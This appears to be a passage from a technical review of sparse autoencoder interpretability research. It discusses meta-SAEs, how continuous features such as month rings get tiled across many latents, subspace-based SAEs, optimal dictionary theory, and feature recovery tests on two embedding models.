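Leask and colleagues also tested whether a latent can be identified from its meta-latents. They gave a language model, GPT-4o-mini, the descriptions of a latent's active meta-latents and asked it to pick the matching latent from five descriptions. It was right for 73% of 1,000 randomly chosen latents, against 20% by chance. The test was fairly easy, because the four wrong answers were random latents, so recognising the general topic would often be enough. GPT-4o-mini had also written each meta-latent's description from examples that included the correct latent.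 Even a good match between descriptions is weak evidence about the network. Shi and colleagues point out that a network need not use a feature that is easy to describe, and they cite SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting points but which scored close to fully trained SAEs on several common tests.

The strongest of the three results is that the meta-latents closely resemble the latents of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents, even though that SAE was trained on GPT-2's activations and the meta-SAE only on decoder directions. When Leask and colleagues replaced the meta-latents' directions with their closest matches from smaller SAEs and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE's reconstruction got only slightly worse. A wide SAE's latents can therefore be described, at least approximately, as combinations of latents from narrower SAEs.

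### Does a latent with parts still count as one unit?

Leask and colleagues conclude that the latents of large SAEs are often not atomic. But their meta-latents leave almost half of the variance unexplained, and some of it may be what makes a latent distinctive. The six meta-latents for Einstein have activations between 0.19 and 0.31. If their directions were at right angles to each other, they would account for only about 37% of the squared length of the Einstein direction. Their descriptions don't single out Einstein either, since all but the one for a capital E also fit Max Planck, another famous German scientist. Leask and colleagues accept that the Einstein latent contains more than these meta-latents capture, but leave open whether the remainder is unique to him or could be divided further.

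The meta-SAE's size is as arbitrary as any other SAE's. One reader pointed out that a small, imperfect meta-SAE could compress even an ideal dictionary by discarding rare properties. One of the developers replied that the directions in an ideal dictionary would have no shared structure for a meta-SAE to find, but was unsure whether such a dictionary is possible or desirable. The developers do not claim to have found the true atoms. They warn that a meta-SAE may itself learn common combinations, and they do not expect stacking more meta-SAEs to produce ever simpler units.

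Another commenter noted that an ordinary SAE learns most from concepts that are common in text, whereas a meta-SAE gives every decoder direction equal weight, however rarely the latent is active. One of the developers found this plausible and added that a concept also has more influence on a meta-SAE if it has split into many latents. Subtypes share parts too, so a meta-SAE could decompose the comma latent into "punctuation" and "comma" just as it decomposes "blue square" into "blue" and "square". Shared structure alone therefore does not show that a latent combines independent properties. Einstein is not a clear example of such a combination either, since he is both German and a scientist in every mention.

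The amount of shared structure also depends on how the dictionary was trained. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) fitted meta-SAEs a quarter as large as the dictionaries they described, again with four active meta-latents on average. The explained variance rose with width for ordinary SAEs, reaching 55% in the largest dictionary, but stayed roughly constant for Matryoshka SAEs and was 42% at that same size. If the shared structure came from the network alone, changing the training method should not have reduced it this much.

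The model may use a latent as a unit even if the latent has real parts. A geometric decomposition of its direction doesn't show whether later layers use "Einstein" as a whole or use "German" and "scientist" separately. The developers tested this in a small experiment by editing GPT-2's "Tokyo" latent. They removed its meta-latents for cities, Japan and names starting with "T", and added one for features of Romance languages from the "Paris" latent. French and the euro became the most likely answers for Tokyo's language and currency, while Japan and Asia stayed ahead of the alternatives for its country and continent. The model can therefore respond to some parts separately. But the experiment covered only three cities, some margins were small, and adding a meta-latent for "-us" endings could make the model place Tokyo in France, which is difficult to explain.

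Levinson's *MetaSAEs* (2026) accepts that a separate latent for Einstein may be justified, but tries to reduce decomposable latents during training. The method trains an SAE and a meta-SAE together and penalises the SAE when the meta-SAE can easily reconstruct the SAE's decoder directions. On GPT-2 large, the best setting reduced the average correlation between latent activations by 7.5% and improved an automated interpretability score by 7.6%, but raised reconstruction error by 9.3%. Only 51.6% of matched latents scored higher than their counterparts in an ordinary SAE. A penalty about three times as strong increased the correlation instead, perhaps because it forced apart directions that belong together.

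Levinson also found that the penalty can divide a latent further. An ordinary SAE had one latent for the word "too", while the jointly trained SAE had one for "too" meaning "excessively" and another for "too" meaning "also".

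## How continuous and multi-dimensional features are cut into many latents

Temperature, age and the time of year vary along a range rather than being present or absent. A language model may represent each of them with a curve in activation space, which a single direction can't capture. An SAE can still reconstruct the curve by giving each short stretch its own latent, which researchers call tiling. A wider dictionary can cut the curve into shorter stretches, so a continuous feature can keep splitting even though it has no natural subtypes.

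### Features that need more than one direction

The months are a well-known example. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, placed the names of months in fixed sentences and examined the activations of the language model Mistral-7B. The months form a ring, the days of the week form another, and ages lie along a curve. Moving a month's activation around the ring changed the model's probabilities for month names, so the ring affects its predictions.

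Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found similar shapes in Llama 3.1 8B. They call these shapes manifolds, a mathematical term for curves and smooth surfaces. Colours lie on a bowl-shaped surface, with hue varying around it. When the researchers moved activations gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the model's output probabilities changed smoothly.

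A ring is a one-dimensional curve, but it takes two perpendicular directions, $v_1$ and $v_2$, to describe it. If its centre is at zero and its radius is 1, the point at angle $\theta$ is

$$x(\theta) = \cos\theta\; v_1 + \sin\theta\; v_2$$

A feature whose values form a ring is two-dimensional. A latent can only add a non-negative multiple of one direction, so it can reproduce only one point of the ring exactly. An SAE can cover the rest by combining a few latents at varying strengths, or by using many latents, each active on a short arc.

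### How many directions a ring needs

Let $M$ be the smallest number of directions that can reconstruct every value of a feature to within an error $\varepsilon$, using at most $k$ of them at a time. Dalili and Mahdavi, who call this the covering number, prove that

$$M \;\ge\; C\,(t/\varepsilon)^{\,d/k\,-\,1} \qquad \text{whenever } k < d$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the feature and $t$ is the length of its activation vector, so $\varepsilon/t$ is the relative error. The constant $C$ depends on $d$, $k$ and how wide a range of directions the feature covers. The bound holds for small enough errors, and only if the feature takes every value in some patch of the sphere of radius $t$.

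If only one direction can be active at a time, the exponent for a ring is 1, so halving the error doubles the bound. For a six-dimensional feature the exponent is 5, so halving the error multiplies the bound by 32. Allowing three directions to be active together lowers that exponent to 1. When $k$, the number of directions that can be active together, reaches the feature's dimension $d$, a set of $d$ perpendicular directions reconstructs every value exactly.

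The number of directions needed to cover the ring can be counted exactly. At a relative error of 10%, one direction covers the points within 5.7 degrees on either side of it. The proof allows negative multiples, so the same direction also covers the opposite arc, for a total of about 23 degrees. Covering the whole ring therefore takes 16 directions, or 32 at 5% error. Latents in an ordinary SAE cannot be negative, so each covers only one arc, and the numbers rise to 32 and 63. Two directions used together, with positive or negative multiples, reconstruct the whole ring with no error. An ordinary SAE can do the same with four latents, one for each end of the two axes.

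An SAE with dozens of active latents can use two for the month, so the bound doesn't force it to tile a ring. The bound matters more for features with many dimensions, or when other features use most of the active latents. Dalili and Mahdavi tested this on artificial activations that each combined four features, with dimensions from 1 to 16. A TopK SAE with 64 active latents, or 16 per feature on average, used about 32 latents for each 16-dimensional feature and explained 93% of the variance within those features. An SAE with 32 active latents used about 647 for each and explained only 47%. Both SAEs used about eight latents for each four-dimensional feature.

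Real months don't quite fit the theorem. If context made no difference, the months would be only twelve points on the ring, and twelve latents could reproduce them exactly, as four latents did for the punctuation marks. In a public SAE for Mistral-7B with 65,536 latents, Dalili and Mahdavi found 77 latents that respond selectively to month names, so the SAE uses neither this twelve-latent solution nor the compact alternative. The 12 latents that dominate around the ring account for only 28% of the total activity of the 77.

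### Extra directions when a basis is enough

The L1 penalty favors tiling even when an SAE has enough active latents for an exact reconstruction. As with a blue square, a point halfway between two perpendicular latents needs two activations that add up to 1.41, while a latent pointing straight at it needs an activation of only 1. For latents spaced evenly around a ring of radius 1, with the two nearest latents reconstructing each point exactly, the average penalty is as follows.

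| Latents around the ring | Average sum of activations |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1.273 |
| 8 | 1.055 |
| 16 | 1.013 |
| 32 | 1.003 |

The sum cannot fall below 1. Adding latents always lowers it, but most of the reduction comes from the first few, and going from 16 to 32 lowers it by only 1%.

Dalili and Mahdavi prove a more general version for features with two or more dimensions whose values are spread evenly over a sphere. A basis of perpendicular directions, one per dimension, can already reconstruct every value, but adding any other direction within the feature's subspace still lowers the average loss, provided λ is below $t/\sqrt{d}$.

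The argument starts with the penalty, which makes activations too small. If the loss uses half the squared error, each active basis latent falls short by λ. In two dimensions, the reconstruction is then off by λ along each axis, or 1.41λ along the diagonal. Activating a new latent lowers the loss when the error along its direction exceeds λ, so activating a diagonal latent lowers it. Spare latents that duplicate the basis are also unstable, because turning one slightly away from its duplicate lowers the loss.

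The proof assumes the best possible activations for every input, which a trained encoder may not find. It also covers only the L1 penalty, so it does not show that TopK training must produce extra directions.

### Tiles or rare features

Latents spent on a ring are unavailable for anything else. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath model the choice in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*. They assume that each latent serves one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular subspaces, which lets them write the average loss as a sum:

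$$\sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i) \qquad \text{with} \qquad \sum_i n_i = N$$

Feature $i$ is present on a fraction $p_i$ of inputs and receives $n_i$ of the $N$ latents, which leaves a loss of $L_i(n_i)$ on that feature. In this model, training finds the allocation with the lowest total loss.

If every feature is either on or off, one latent is enough for each. The best dictionary then has one latent for each of the $N$ most common features, which agrees with the frequency rule for Claude 3 Sonnet. If a feature is continuous, however, each additional latent still lowers its loss a little.

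The outcome depends on two exponents. Frequencies fall with rank as $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, so a larger α means that rare features are rarer. The loss on each feature falls as $n_i^{-\beta}$, so a smaller β means that tiling brings slow but lasting improvement. If α is less than β, the number of features with at least one latent grows in proportion to the width of the dictionary. If β is less than α, it grows only as

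$$D(N) \propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, for example, a dictionary ten times as wide represents only five times as many features. The fraction of latents that represent a new feature shrinks towards zero as the dictionary grows.

A single continuous feature can take up most of a dictionary's latents. Michaud and colleagues simulated a dictionary in which the most common feature was continuous and the rest were on or off, with α = 0.5. When β was much smaller than α, 100 million latents represented only 3 million features, and nearly all the other latents tiled the continuous one. At β = 0.05, the 97-millionth tile lowers the loss on the continuous feature by only about 2 parts in 10 billion, but that feature is the most common one. A latent for a feature near rank 3 million removes all the loss on that feature, but the feature is so rare that the average gain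 is about the same.

Whether β is ever that small depends on the shape of the feature. Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on one artificial shape at a time. A ring used dozens of latents before the loss levelled off. Spheres with more dimensions used at least 10,000, with β near 0.05 for six to eight dimensions. In all these tests, the feature had the same strength on every input. When its strength instead varied between 0.5 and 2, the loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension, one for each end of each axis.

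The encoder probably explains the difference. On a ring of radius 1, a ReLU latent with a high threshold is active on a short arc. Doubling the feature's strength makes that arc much wider, and halving the strength keeps the latent off. Latents without a threshold work at every strength, and four of them can reconstruct a plane. The earlier proof does not have this problem because it assumes the best activations for each input. Dalili and Mahdavi's TopK SAEs also used about two latents per dimension when they had enough active latents.

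Michaud and colleagues consider this the strongest argument that tiling may not be a serious problem in practice, since features in real models vary in strength. They leave open which regime real SAEs are in. To estimate α, they ranked the latents of two Gemma Scope SAEs by how often they are active, and found that the frequency falls with an exponent of 0.57 in one and 0.74 in the other. They read this as an α between 0.5 and 0.7. But in their model, frequency falls with an exponent of 1 + α, so these measurements would make α negative. Splitting also changes how often latents are active, so latent frequencies are poor estimates of feature frequencies.

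They also looked for tiles directly. If a ring is divided into 32 tiles, neighbouring tiles point in almost the same direction, with a cosine of 0.98. Few latents in the Gemma Scope SAEs had a neighbour that close. In some of the SAEs, between 10 and 100 latents had a cosine above 0.97 with their nearest neighbour, but in the one SAE they examined, those neighbours were dead. This counts against very fine tiling of simple shapes, but not against coarser tiling, since twelve evenly spaced month latents would have a cosine of only 0.87 with their neighbours.

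### Tiling in Llama 3.1 8B

Bhalla and colleagues looked for coarser tiling in features they already knew to be continuous. They trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B: L1, JumpReLU, TopK, Matryoshka and BatchTopK (which fixes the average number of active latents over a batch of inputs). The dictionaries had 8 or 16 times as many latents as the layer has dimensions, with an L0 of 64, 128 or 256.

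For each feature, latents were added one at a time, always choosing the one that explained most of the remaining variance. The explained variance kept rising well after the number of latents exceeded the feature's number of dimensions, which is about how many a compact representation would need. Individual latents responded to limited parts of the feature, such as one day of the week, and these parts overlapped.

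Most of the SAEs divided years in an unexpected way, with some latents for the last digit, each active for one year in ten, and others that carried information about the decade. This resembles the colour-and-shape example more than a row of tiles, because two latents together can identify a year that neither identifies alone.

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two kinds of tiling. In shattering, latents divide a feature into nearly separate pieces. In dilution, many redundant latents overlap, and no small group covers the whole feature. They judge that the Llama SAEs mostly show dilution. In their artificial data, very few active latents led to shattering and very many led to dilution, with compact solutions most common in between, so raising L0 (the number of latents active per input) does not reliably prevent tiling.

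These experiments show tiling in finished dictionaries of two widths, but they do not trace one feature through a series of growing dictionaries. They support the idea that splitting can come from tiling, but do not measure how much splitting comes from it.

Matching latents by decoder direction can fail for these features. Two latents a quarter of the way around a ring from each other have perpendicular decoder directions, so their cosine is zero and they look unrelated. For latents tied to colours, days and temperature, Bhalla and colleagues found that decoder cosines failed to recover the three groups. Measuring how often latents were active together worked better, as did a statistical model that estimates whether two latents tend to be active together or apart after accounting for the others. The test used only three latents per feature, but the same geometry applies to stitching. A new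 latent more than 46 degrees from its nearest counterpart in the narrower dictionary has a cosine below 0.7 and would count as novel, even if both belong to the same ring.

### Giving a latent more than one direction

If single directions cause the splitting, an SAE could use small groups of directions instead. Dalili and Mahdavi's Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoder (SASA) divides its decoder directions into groups that switch on and off together. On each input, it keeps the few groups whose activation vectors are longest. Within an active group, activations can take any values, positive or negative, without a sparsity penalty. A two-dimensional ring then fits in one group, and dividing it among several no longer has a sparsity benefit. A separate penalty discourages groups from using unnecessary dimensions.

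An experiment on GPT-2 small compared SASA with three other types of SAE. Each SAE had 24,576 decoder directions and about 120 active coefficients per token, which SASA arranged in 20 active groups of six.

| Measure | SASA | Best of TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction loss recovered | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Absorption in concept families | 23.9% | 46.4% |
| Accuracy in naming the family member | 86.2% | 68.9% |
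| Score for descriptions of latents or groups | 83.2% | 88.4% |

The concept families are sets such as weekdays, months and colours. Absorption here measures how much of a family's representation comes from latents other than its main ones. The accuracy test measures how well a classifier can identify which weekday or month is present from a single SASA group, or from up to six ordinary latents. SASA has much lower absorption and much higher accuracy, so its groups hold more of each family in one place.

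However, SASA's reconstructions are worse. They fail to recover 1.3% of the prediction loss, about four times as much as the best alternative. Its groups are also somewhat harder to describe, as expected if one group covers all the months.

The groups influence the model's output. In Mistral-7B, removing the part of an activation that lay in the month group's subspace cut the probability of a month name from 86% to 41% on prompts that called for one. Removing a random subspace of the same size had no effect.

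Group size is another setting to choose. In a smaller GPT-2 dictionary with 30 active numbers, reducing the groups from six directions to two cut absorption in the first-letter task from 14.9% to 7.7%, but raised it for concept families from 7.9% to 19.3%. Large groups can also use more dimensions than simple features need. On artificial data, groups that matched one-dimensional features still used about four dimensions, even with the penalty on extra ones.

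Features can split among groups as well. In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) tested a similar design that *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) introduced for vision models. On 128 artificial features, half of them curved, the design had an average recovery score of 0.77 out of 1, compared with 0.36 for an ordinary SAE. Some features were still split between two groups, even when there were exactly as many groups as features. Changing how the groups compete during training raised the share of well-recovered features from 77% to 90%. In real vision models, they found most features spread over several groups.

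### Over-splitting a property with two values

SAEs can also split a feature that has only two values into many latents, which Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) call over-splitting in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*. Their example is whether the recipient's name comes first or second in sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 small should complete with "Mary". Their SAEs spread this position property over ten or more latents.

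Makelov and colleagues averaged GPT-2's activations over prompts with each value of the property, which gave one direction for "first" and one for "second". Swapping one direction for the other produced the expected prediction more than 80% of the time. The SAEs therefore split a property that two directions represent well enough to control the model.

The extra latents appeared even though other features in the same activations still lacked clear latents. Dictionaries of up to 8,192 latents never had clear latents for more than 22 of the 216 possible names of the giver. Makelov and colleagues attribute the missing names mainly to their slightly weaker signal, so using fewer latents for position might not have recovered them.

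Chance does not fully explain the split either. SAEs trained with different seeds or on different sets of prompts learned position latents that were more alike than chance would predict. An experiment by Makelov and colleagues suggests another cause. On artificial data made of two round clouds of points, 1,000 random latents did better than the best two. Two latents can reproduce the centres of the clouds but not the scatter around them, while a large dictionary can also match part of the scatter. They found that a large enough random dictionary does better than the best two latents at any strength of the L1 penalty, even with unlimited training data.

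An SAE can therefore tile scatter in many directions much as it tiles a feature with many dimensions. Makelov and colleagues avoid calling the over-splitting in GPT-2 a failure, since the two-valued property may not be part of the sparsest description of what GPT-2 computes.

### How many features is a ring?

The months could count as one feature (the ring), two (its dimensions), twelve (the months) or as many as the latents that tile the ring. The number of latents is a poor guide to the network's structure because it depends on the error allowed. A ring needs 32 one-way latents at 10% error and 63 at 5%. Michaud and colleagues count the ring once, however many latents tile it, so 100 million latents can amount to 3 million features. In a real network, however, nobody knows which latents to count together.

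A ring also has no unique pair of directions, because any two perpendicular directions in its plane describe it equally well. Bhalla and colleagues suggest this may be one reason why SAEs trained with different seeds find different latents. That would fit Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that unstable latents occupy much the same region in every run. The plane is the same whichever pair is chosen, so a ring may still have a canonical unit, but it would be a subspace rather than a latent.

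Even then, researchers have to decide where one subspace ends and the next begins. One SASA group in GPT-2 responds to days, months, years and seasons, each in its own part of the group's six dimensions, and could count as one feature for time or as four. The number of dimensions assigned to a feature also depends on a cutoff. On prompts about time, Dalili and Mahdavi needed 14 dimensions to explain 90% of the variance in GPT-2's activations, and a higher cutoff would require more.

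## Whether splitting ends as dictionaries keep growing

A feature that covers four punctuation marks seems like it should eventually run out of parts to split into, while a continuous feature might keep splitting forever. Two results from 2026 give opposite impressions of what happens as dictionaries keep growing. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* shows that, under an L1 penalty, the best dictionary keeps splitting features until it has roughly one latent per input. Peng and colleagues argue that networks build their representations from a fixed list of features, and that wider dictionaries recover more of this list, including general features that narrower dictionaries had lost.

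### One latent for every input

A single "blue square" latent has a lower L1 penalty than separate latents for "blue" and "square". The same applies to any two latents that have different directions and are active on the same input, because one latent pointing along their combined contribution could add the same vector with an activation smaller than the sum of theirs. If the two activations are 3 and 4 and the directions are at right angles, the L1 sum falls from 7 to 5.

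A dictionary with enough spare latents can make this replacement for every input that activates two latents. Dorrell, building on a 2008 proof by Francis Bach and colleagues, concludes that a dictionary with one latent per input reaches the lowest possible loss. The argument doesn't depend on what the inputs mean, so it would also apply to random vectors. Splitting at extreme widths can therefore be explained without referring to concepts.

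### Where division stops

A dictionary can often reach the lowest loss with fewer latents than inputs. A latent adds multiples of its direction to the offset $b_d$, so a single latent can serve every input on a straight ray that starts at the offset. Inputs close to the offset need no latent at all. If an input lies at distance $r$ from the offset and has a latent pointing straight at it, the best activation is

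$$a = \max\left(r - \tfrac{\lambda}{2},\; 0\right)$$

where λ is the coefficient of the L1 penalty. The number of latents at which division stops is therefore the number of rays needed to pass through every input more than λ/2 from the offset. (Dorrell writes the coefficient as 2λ, which makes the distance λ.) When λ is close to zero, the best offset is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the inputs.

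The four punctuation marks lie on four rays, so splitting stops at four latents. The marks could vary in overall strength without needing more latents, because a stronger comma lies on the same ray as a weaker one. But if the strength of "punctuation" varied separately from the strength of "comma", each ratio between them would give a new ray, and commas alone could take up any number of latents.

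Dorrell also trained small dictionaries with more latents than the data required. On points arranged in a cross in two dimensions, only four of 30 latents became active, one for each arm. Data on a single line never needs more than two latents, one for each side of the offset. If the lowest value makes up more than half of the data, the offset equals that value and one latent is enough. Dorrell suggests that this explains why latents in Gemma 2 that are active on 10% to 50% of tokens come in pairs with opposite directions.

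A new latent can lower the loss as long as the dictionary reconstructs some input with an error longer than λ/2, where λ is the weight of the L1 penalty. In an ideal L1 dictionary, the error on an input extends exactly λ/2 along the direction of each active latent, because the penalty is the same for each unit of activation. If two active latents have different directions, the error must extend λ/2 along both, so its total length exceeds λ/2. Splitting is therefore complete only when no input activates two latents with different directions.

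Real dictionaries are far from this point. The GPT-2 series that Leask and colleagues used has about 40 active latents per token. If those latents were at right angles to each other, an ideal dictionary's error would be at least $\sqrt{40}$ (about 6.3) times the stopping threshold. The ideal is a reasonable guide, at least for how far the error extends along active latents. In a public GPT-2 dictionary with 24,576 latents, Dorrell measured a median of 2.38 for this distance, close to the λ/2 of about 2.32 that the training settings imply.

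However, the benefit of further splitting becomes small long before it reaches zero. On a ring, for instance, most of the benefit comes from the first few latents, so in a dictionary of limited width, the remaining latents may be more useful for representing something else.

### How wide is wide enough?

A token's activation vector changes slightly with its context, so few vectors point in exactly the same direction. Bricken and colleagues trained their autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors. A dictionary with one latent for each vector would be about 61,000 times as wide as the widest one they trained.

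To prove that a dictionary is the best possible, Dorrell rewrites the loss so that it becomes convex. Any dictionary that small changes cannot improve is then optimal. This works for $N$ inputs if the dictionary has at least $N(N+1)/2$ latents. For 8 billion inputs, that is about $3.2 \times 10^{19}$ latents. Even the 65,024 tokens in one of Dorrell's GPT-2 tests would require 2.1 billion.

The result holds without anyone training an enormously wide dictionary. If a dictionary of ordinary width passes the test on errors, the proof can pad it with dead latents until the problem is convex. Dead latents change neither the reconstruction nor the penalty, so the original dictionary must already have been the best possible. The number of rays determines where splitting stops, not the width used in the proof.

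The theory behind this limit leaves out the encoder. A ReLU encoder cannot give a single activation vector its own latent if other vectors surround it, because each latent is active on everything to one side of a flat boundary. An SAE in use may therefore be unable to divide its inputs more finely, even when doing so would lower the loss.

Training may also fail to find the best dictionary even when the encoder could represent it. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* describes 3,500 L1 SAEs trained on artificial data with 256 known features in 64 dimensions. In some versions of the data, certain features occurred only together with a parent. In theory, the best dictionary for two such features on their own merges the child with its parent, but none of the 3,500 SAEs contained a merged latent or recovered all the features. In the 200 runs that followed the original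 protocol exactly, the SAEs reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but the share of latents they activated was 10 to 28 times too large. At the most favourable settings, the cosine between the typical feature and its closest latent was only 0.73, and training for twice as long made no real difference.

The cause of the mismatch is unclear, because this is one artificial setting and the two-feature proof assumes ideal activations. But the mismatch is a good reason not to assume that a theorem about the best dictionary describes trained ones. The same caution applies to the second theory, which also assumes that training gets reasonably close to the lowest loss.

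### A finite list of atomic features

Peng and colleagues begin with a postulate about the network. For every text $x$, the network's vector $f(x)$ is a sum of atomic directions:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i(x)\, a_i$$

Under the postulate, there are $M$ atomic features, and at most $K$ of them are present in any one text. Feature $i$ has a fixed direction $a_i$ and a nonnegative strength $z_i(x)$. For example, a headline about Djokovic overwhelming Nadal at Wimbledon might combine features for tennis, each of the two players, England and a decisive victory. The postulate also requires that no combination of up to $2K$ atomic directions comes close to cancelling out, since otherwise two different sets of features could produce the same vector.

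They prove from this that the atomic dictionary is unique in a fairly strong sense, provided that texts are varied enough for every group of $K$ features to occur together at many different combinations of strengths. Then no dictionary can reproduce all the vectors with fewer than $K$ active latents per text, because $K$ independently varying strengths fill a $K$-dimensional space, which finitely many lower-dimensional spaces cannot cover. A dictionary with fewer than $M$ latents can reproduce them all only by activating at least $2K$ latents on some texts. A dictionary with exactly $M$ latents and $K$ active per text has to be the atomic one, apart from the order of its latents.

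They explain the intuition with an analogy to vocabulary. Someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day could invent the word "sidewalktree" and save a word each time. But to describe a tree standing alone, that person would need "sidewalktree" and another invented word, "nosidewalk". Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" also add only two words to the vocabulary, and they work in more situations.

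If the postulate is true, atomic features are a precise version of the "true features" that Bricken and colleagues conjectured, and come close to what Leask and colleagues call canonical units. The theorem cannot show that the postulate is true. Peng and colleagues note that a conclusion this strong might be a reason to doubt the postulate, so they look for consequences they can test in SAEs.

### Recovery from common to rare

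Any real dictionary is probably narrower than the full list of atomic features. The theory's main result, the recovery principle, describes what a dictionary of $m$ latents learns when $m$ is smaller than $M$. Let $p_i$ be the fraction of texts that contain feature $i$, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of these fractions for all features beyond the $m$ most common. The dictionary is certain to recover feature $i$ if

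$$p_i \;\ge\; C\, T(m)$$

where the constant $C$ does not depend on $m$ or $M$. As the dictionary widens, the rare features left over make up a smaller total, so the condition admits more features, starting with the most common. A recovered feature has a latent with nearly the same direction that is active on nearly the same texts.

The proof works by elimination. If the loss is low enough, the dictionary must represent each common group of $K$ features with a matching group of $K$ latents. If "cat" is the only feature shared by all the groups that include it, the matching groups of latents also share just one latent, which must be the latent for "cat".

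The theorem's guarantee is weak in practice. If a feature's frequency falls with the square of its rank, the number of features guaranteed to be recovered grows only with the square root of the dictionary's width, so making the dictionary 32 times as wide raises that number only about 5.7 times. In simulations with known features, SAEs recovered far more features than the theorem guarantees.

Parent and child features need a separate theorem, because "pet" is in every group that contains "cat". The groups with "cat" therefore share two latents, as do the groups with "dog". The only latent in both pairs is the one for "pet". The hierarchical theorem covers families with one parent and two children. Under this theorem, a wide enough dictionary has a latent active on the whole family and one for each child. The theorem determines when these latents are active, but their exact directions can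 still vary.

The theory therefore predicts that a general latent lost to splitting will come back. Peng and colleagues illustrate this with a network that represents a cat as "pet" plus "cat" and a dog as "pet" plus "dog". A single latent does best with a blend of all three directions, which is active on both animals. With two latents, the best choice is one for "pet + cat" and one for "pet + dog", so no latent covers pets in general. With three, "pet", "cat" and "dog" can each have their own latent. They call the mixed directions molecules and expect them to break up into atoms as the dictionary grows.

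The example shows that the parent can return but doesn't explain why it should. If "pet" and "cat" always have the same strength, two latents already reconstruct both animals perfectly, and a third adds nothing. But if an input has "pet" at 0.4 and "cat" at 1, the "pet + cat" latent alone leaves a squared error of at least 0.18, while separate latents leave none. The theorem assumes that strengths vary in this way, so the prediction depends on how much they vary in real networks.

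### Tests on two embedding models

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b, two models that turn a text into a single vector for use in search. They embedded about 90 million questions, answers and passages, then trained TopK SAEs with widths from 512 to 131,072, doubling at each step. They also raised the number of active latents, $k$, from 32 in the four narrowest dictionaries to 64 in the middle three and 128 in the widest two.

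If dictionaries recover a growing list of features, the latents of a narrow dictionary should reappear in every wider one. About 70% of directions in the 4,096-latent dictionaries did. For the Gemini model, the controls with a new seed show how much of the mismatch arises without any change in width:

| Width | Matched in a same-width dictionary with a new seed | Matched in every wider dictionary |
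|---|---|---|
| 512 | 91.8% | 59.2% |
| 4,096 | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| 32,768 | 54.5% | 48.5% |

At 512 latents, retraining with a new seed changes little, so most of the missing matches are due to width, as one would expect if the narrowest dictionary contains many broad latents that later divide. At 32,768, almost half of the latents fail to reappear after retraining at the same width, and this share is only 6 percentage points higher in the wider dictionaries. However, there are only two wider dictionaries to compare at this size, versus eight for the narrowest.

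The 70% figure depends partly on $k$. When Peng and colleagues retrained the 4,096-latent dictionaries with $k$ set to 128 and compared them with the same wider dictionaries, 59% of Gemini directions and 64% of Nemotron directions reappeared.

More common latents were more likely to survive, as the theory predicts. In the Gemini dictionaries with 16,384 to 65,536 latents, a surviving latent was more common than a non-surviving one in about 80% of random pairs. For Nemotron, the figure was between 82% and 92%. The link was weaker in the narrowest dictionaries. These results support the theory only moderately, because rare latents have fewer training examples and may fail to reappear because the SAE learned them badly.

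K-means, a method that sorts texts into a chosen number of clusters, shows what pure splitting would look like. Each text belongs to exactly one cluster, so the clusters have to shrink as their number grows. Wide SAEs instead kept about as many common latents as narrow SAEs and added more rare ones. Peng and colleagues warn that some of this difference follows necessarily from how width and sparsity are defined.

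The theory also predicts that dictionaries trained on different texts should share the features common in both. The researchers trained dictionaries of 16,384 latents on five collections of text, including one built from Wikipedia and one without it. Between 26% and 59% of directions matched, depending on the pair. As a baseline, they used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data varies most. At most 15% of its directions matched, with a median of 1%.

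Among the five collections, eight of the ten possible pairs share at least one source dataset. However, a 100% match rate was unrealistic. Even retraining on the same data matched only 87% of directions at 4,096 latents and 54.5% at 32,768, so the seed probably accounts for a large part of the mismatch at 16,384 too.

The two embedding models also share some features. At 131,072 latents, about 11,000 Gemini latents (8% of the dictionary) had a Nemotron counterpart with an activation correlation of at least 0.7. These include latents for trade tariffs, comments in source code and species of milkvetch. Both dictionaries were trained on nearly the same texts and with the same method, so the agreement could come from the texts or the method as well as from the networks.

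### Parents that vanish and return

Peng and colleagues tested whether general and specific latents can coexist, using three hierarchies with known labels: the first one or two letters of 200,000 English words, the countries and continents of 69,182 cities, and the biological classification of 123,495 species. For each category, they picked the single latent that best detected it on half of the data, then measured that latent's F1 score on the other half.

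At every level of all three hierarchies, the average score was highest in one of the two widest dictionaries. This suggests that wider dictionaries do not only trade general latents for specific ones, because that trade should have lowered scores for continents and kingdoms while raising those for countries and genera. The continent scores came from embedding the question "what continent is [city] in", because no dictionary could reliably detect a city's continent from its name alone.

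Some parents did disappear and come back. The clearest example is the Gemini latent for words that begin with "a". The table shows the share of words it detected in four groups:

| Width | $k$ | "ah" words | "ab" words | "ap" words | "as" words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At 2,048 latents, the best "a" latent misses most words that begin with "ab", "ap" or "as", and three other latents cover those groups. Someone comparing only the first two dictionaries would conclude that the general latent had split. At 131,072, one latent again covers the whole letter, and all four groups also have separate latents. Peng and colleagues call this temporary loss mesoscale feature splitting because it happens at intermediate sizes.

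The latents' directions also changed. At 2,048 latents, the "ab" latent was mostly "ab" plus a substantial part of "a", like the "pet + cat" molecule. As the dictionary grew from 32,768 to 131,072 latents, the median cosine similarity among latents for "a" and its two-letter groups fell from 0.14 to 0.01, as expected if each latent stops including part of "a".

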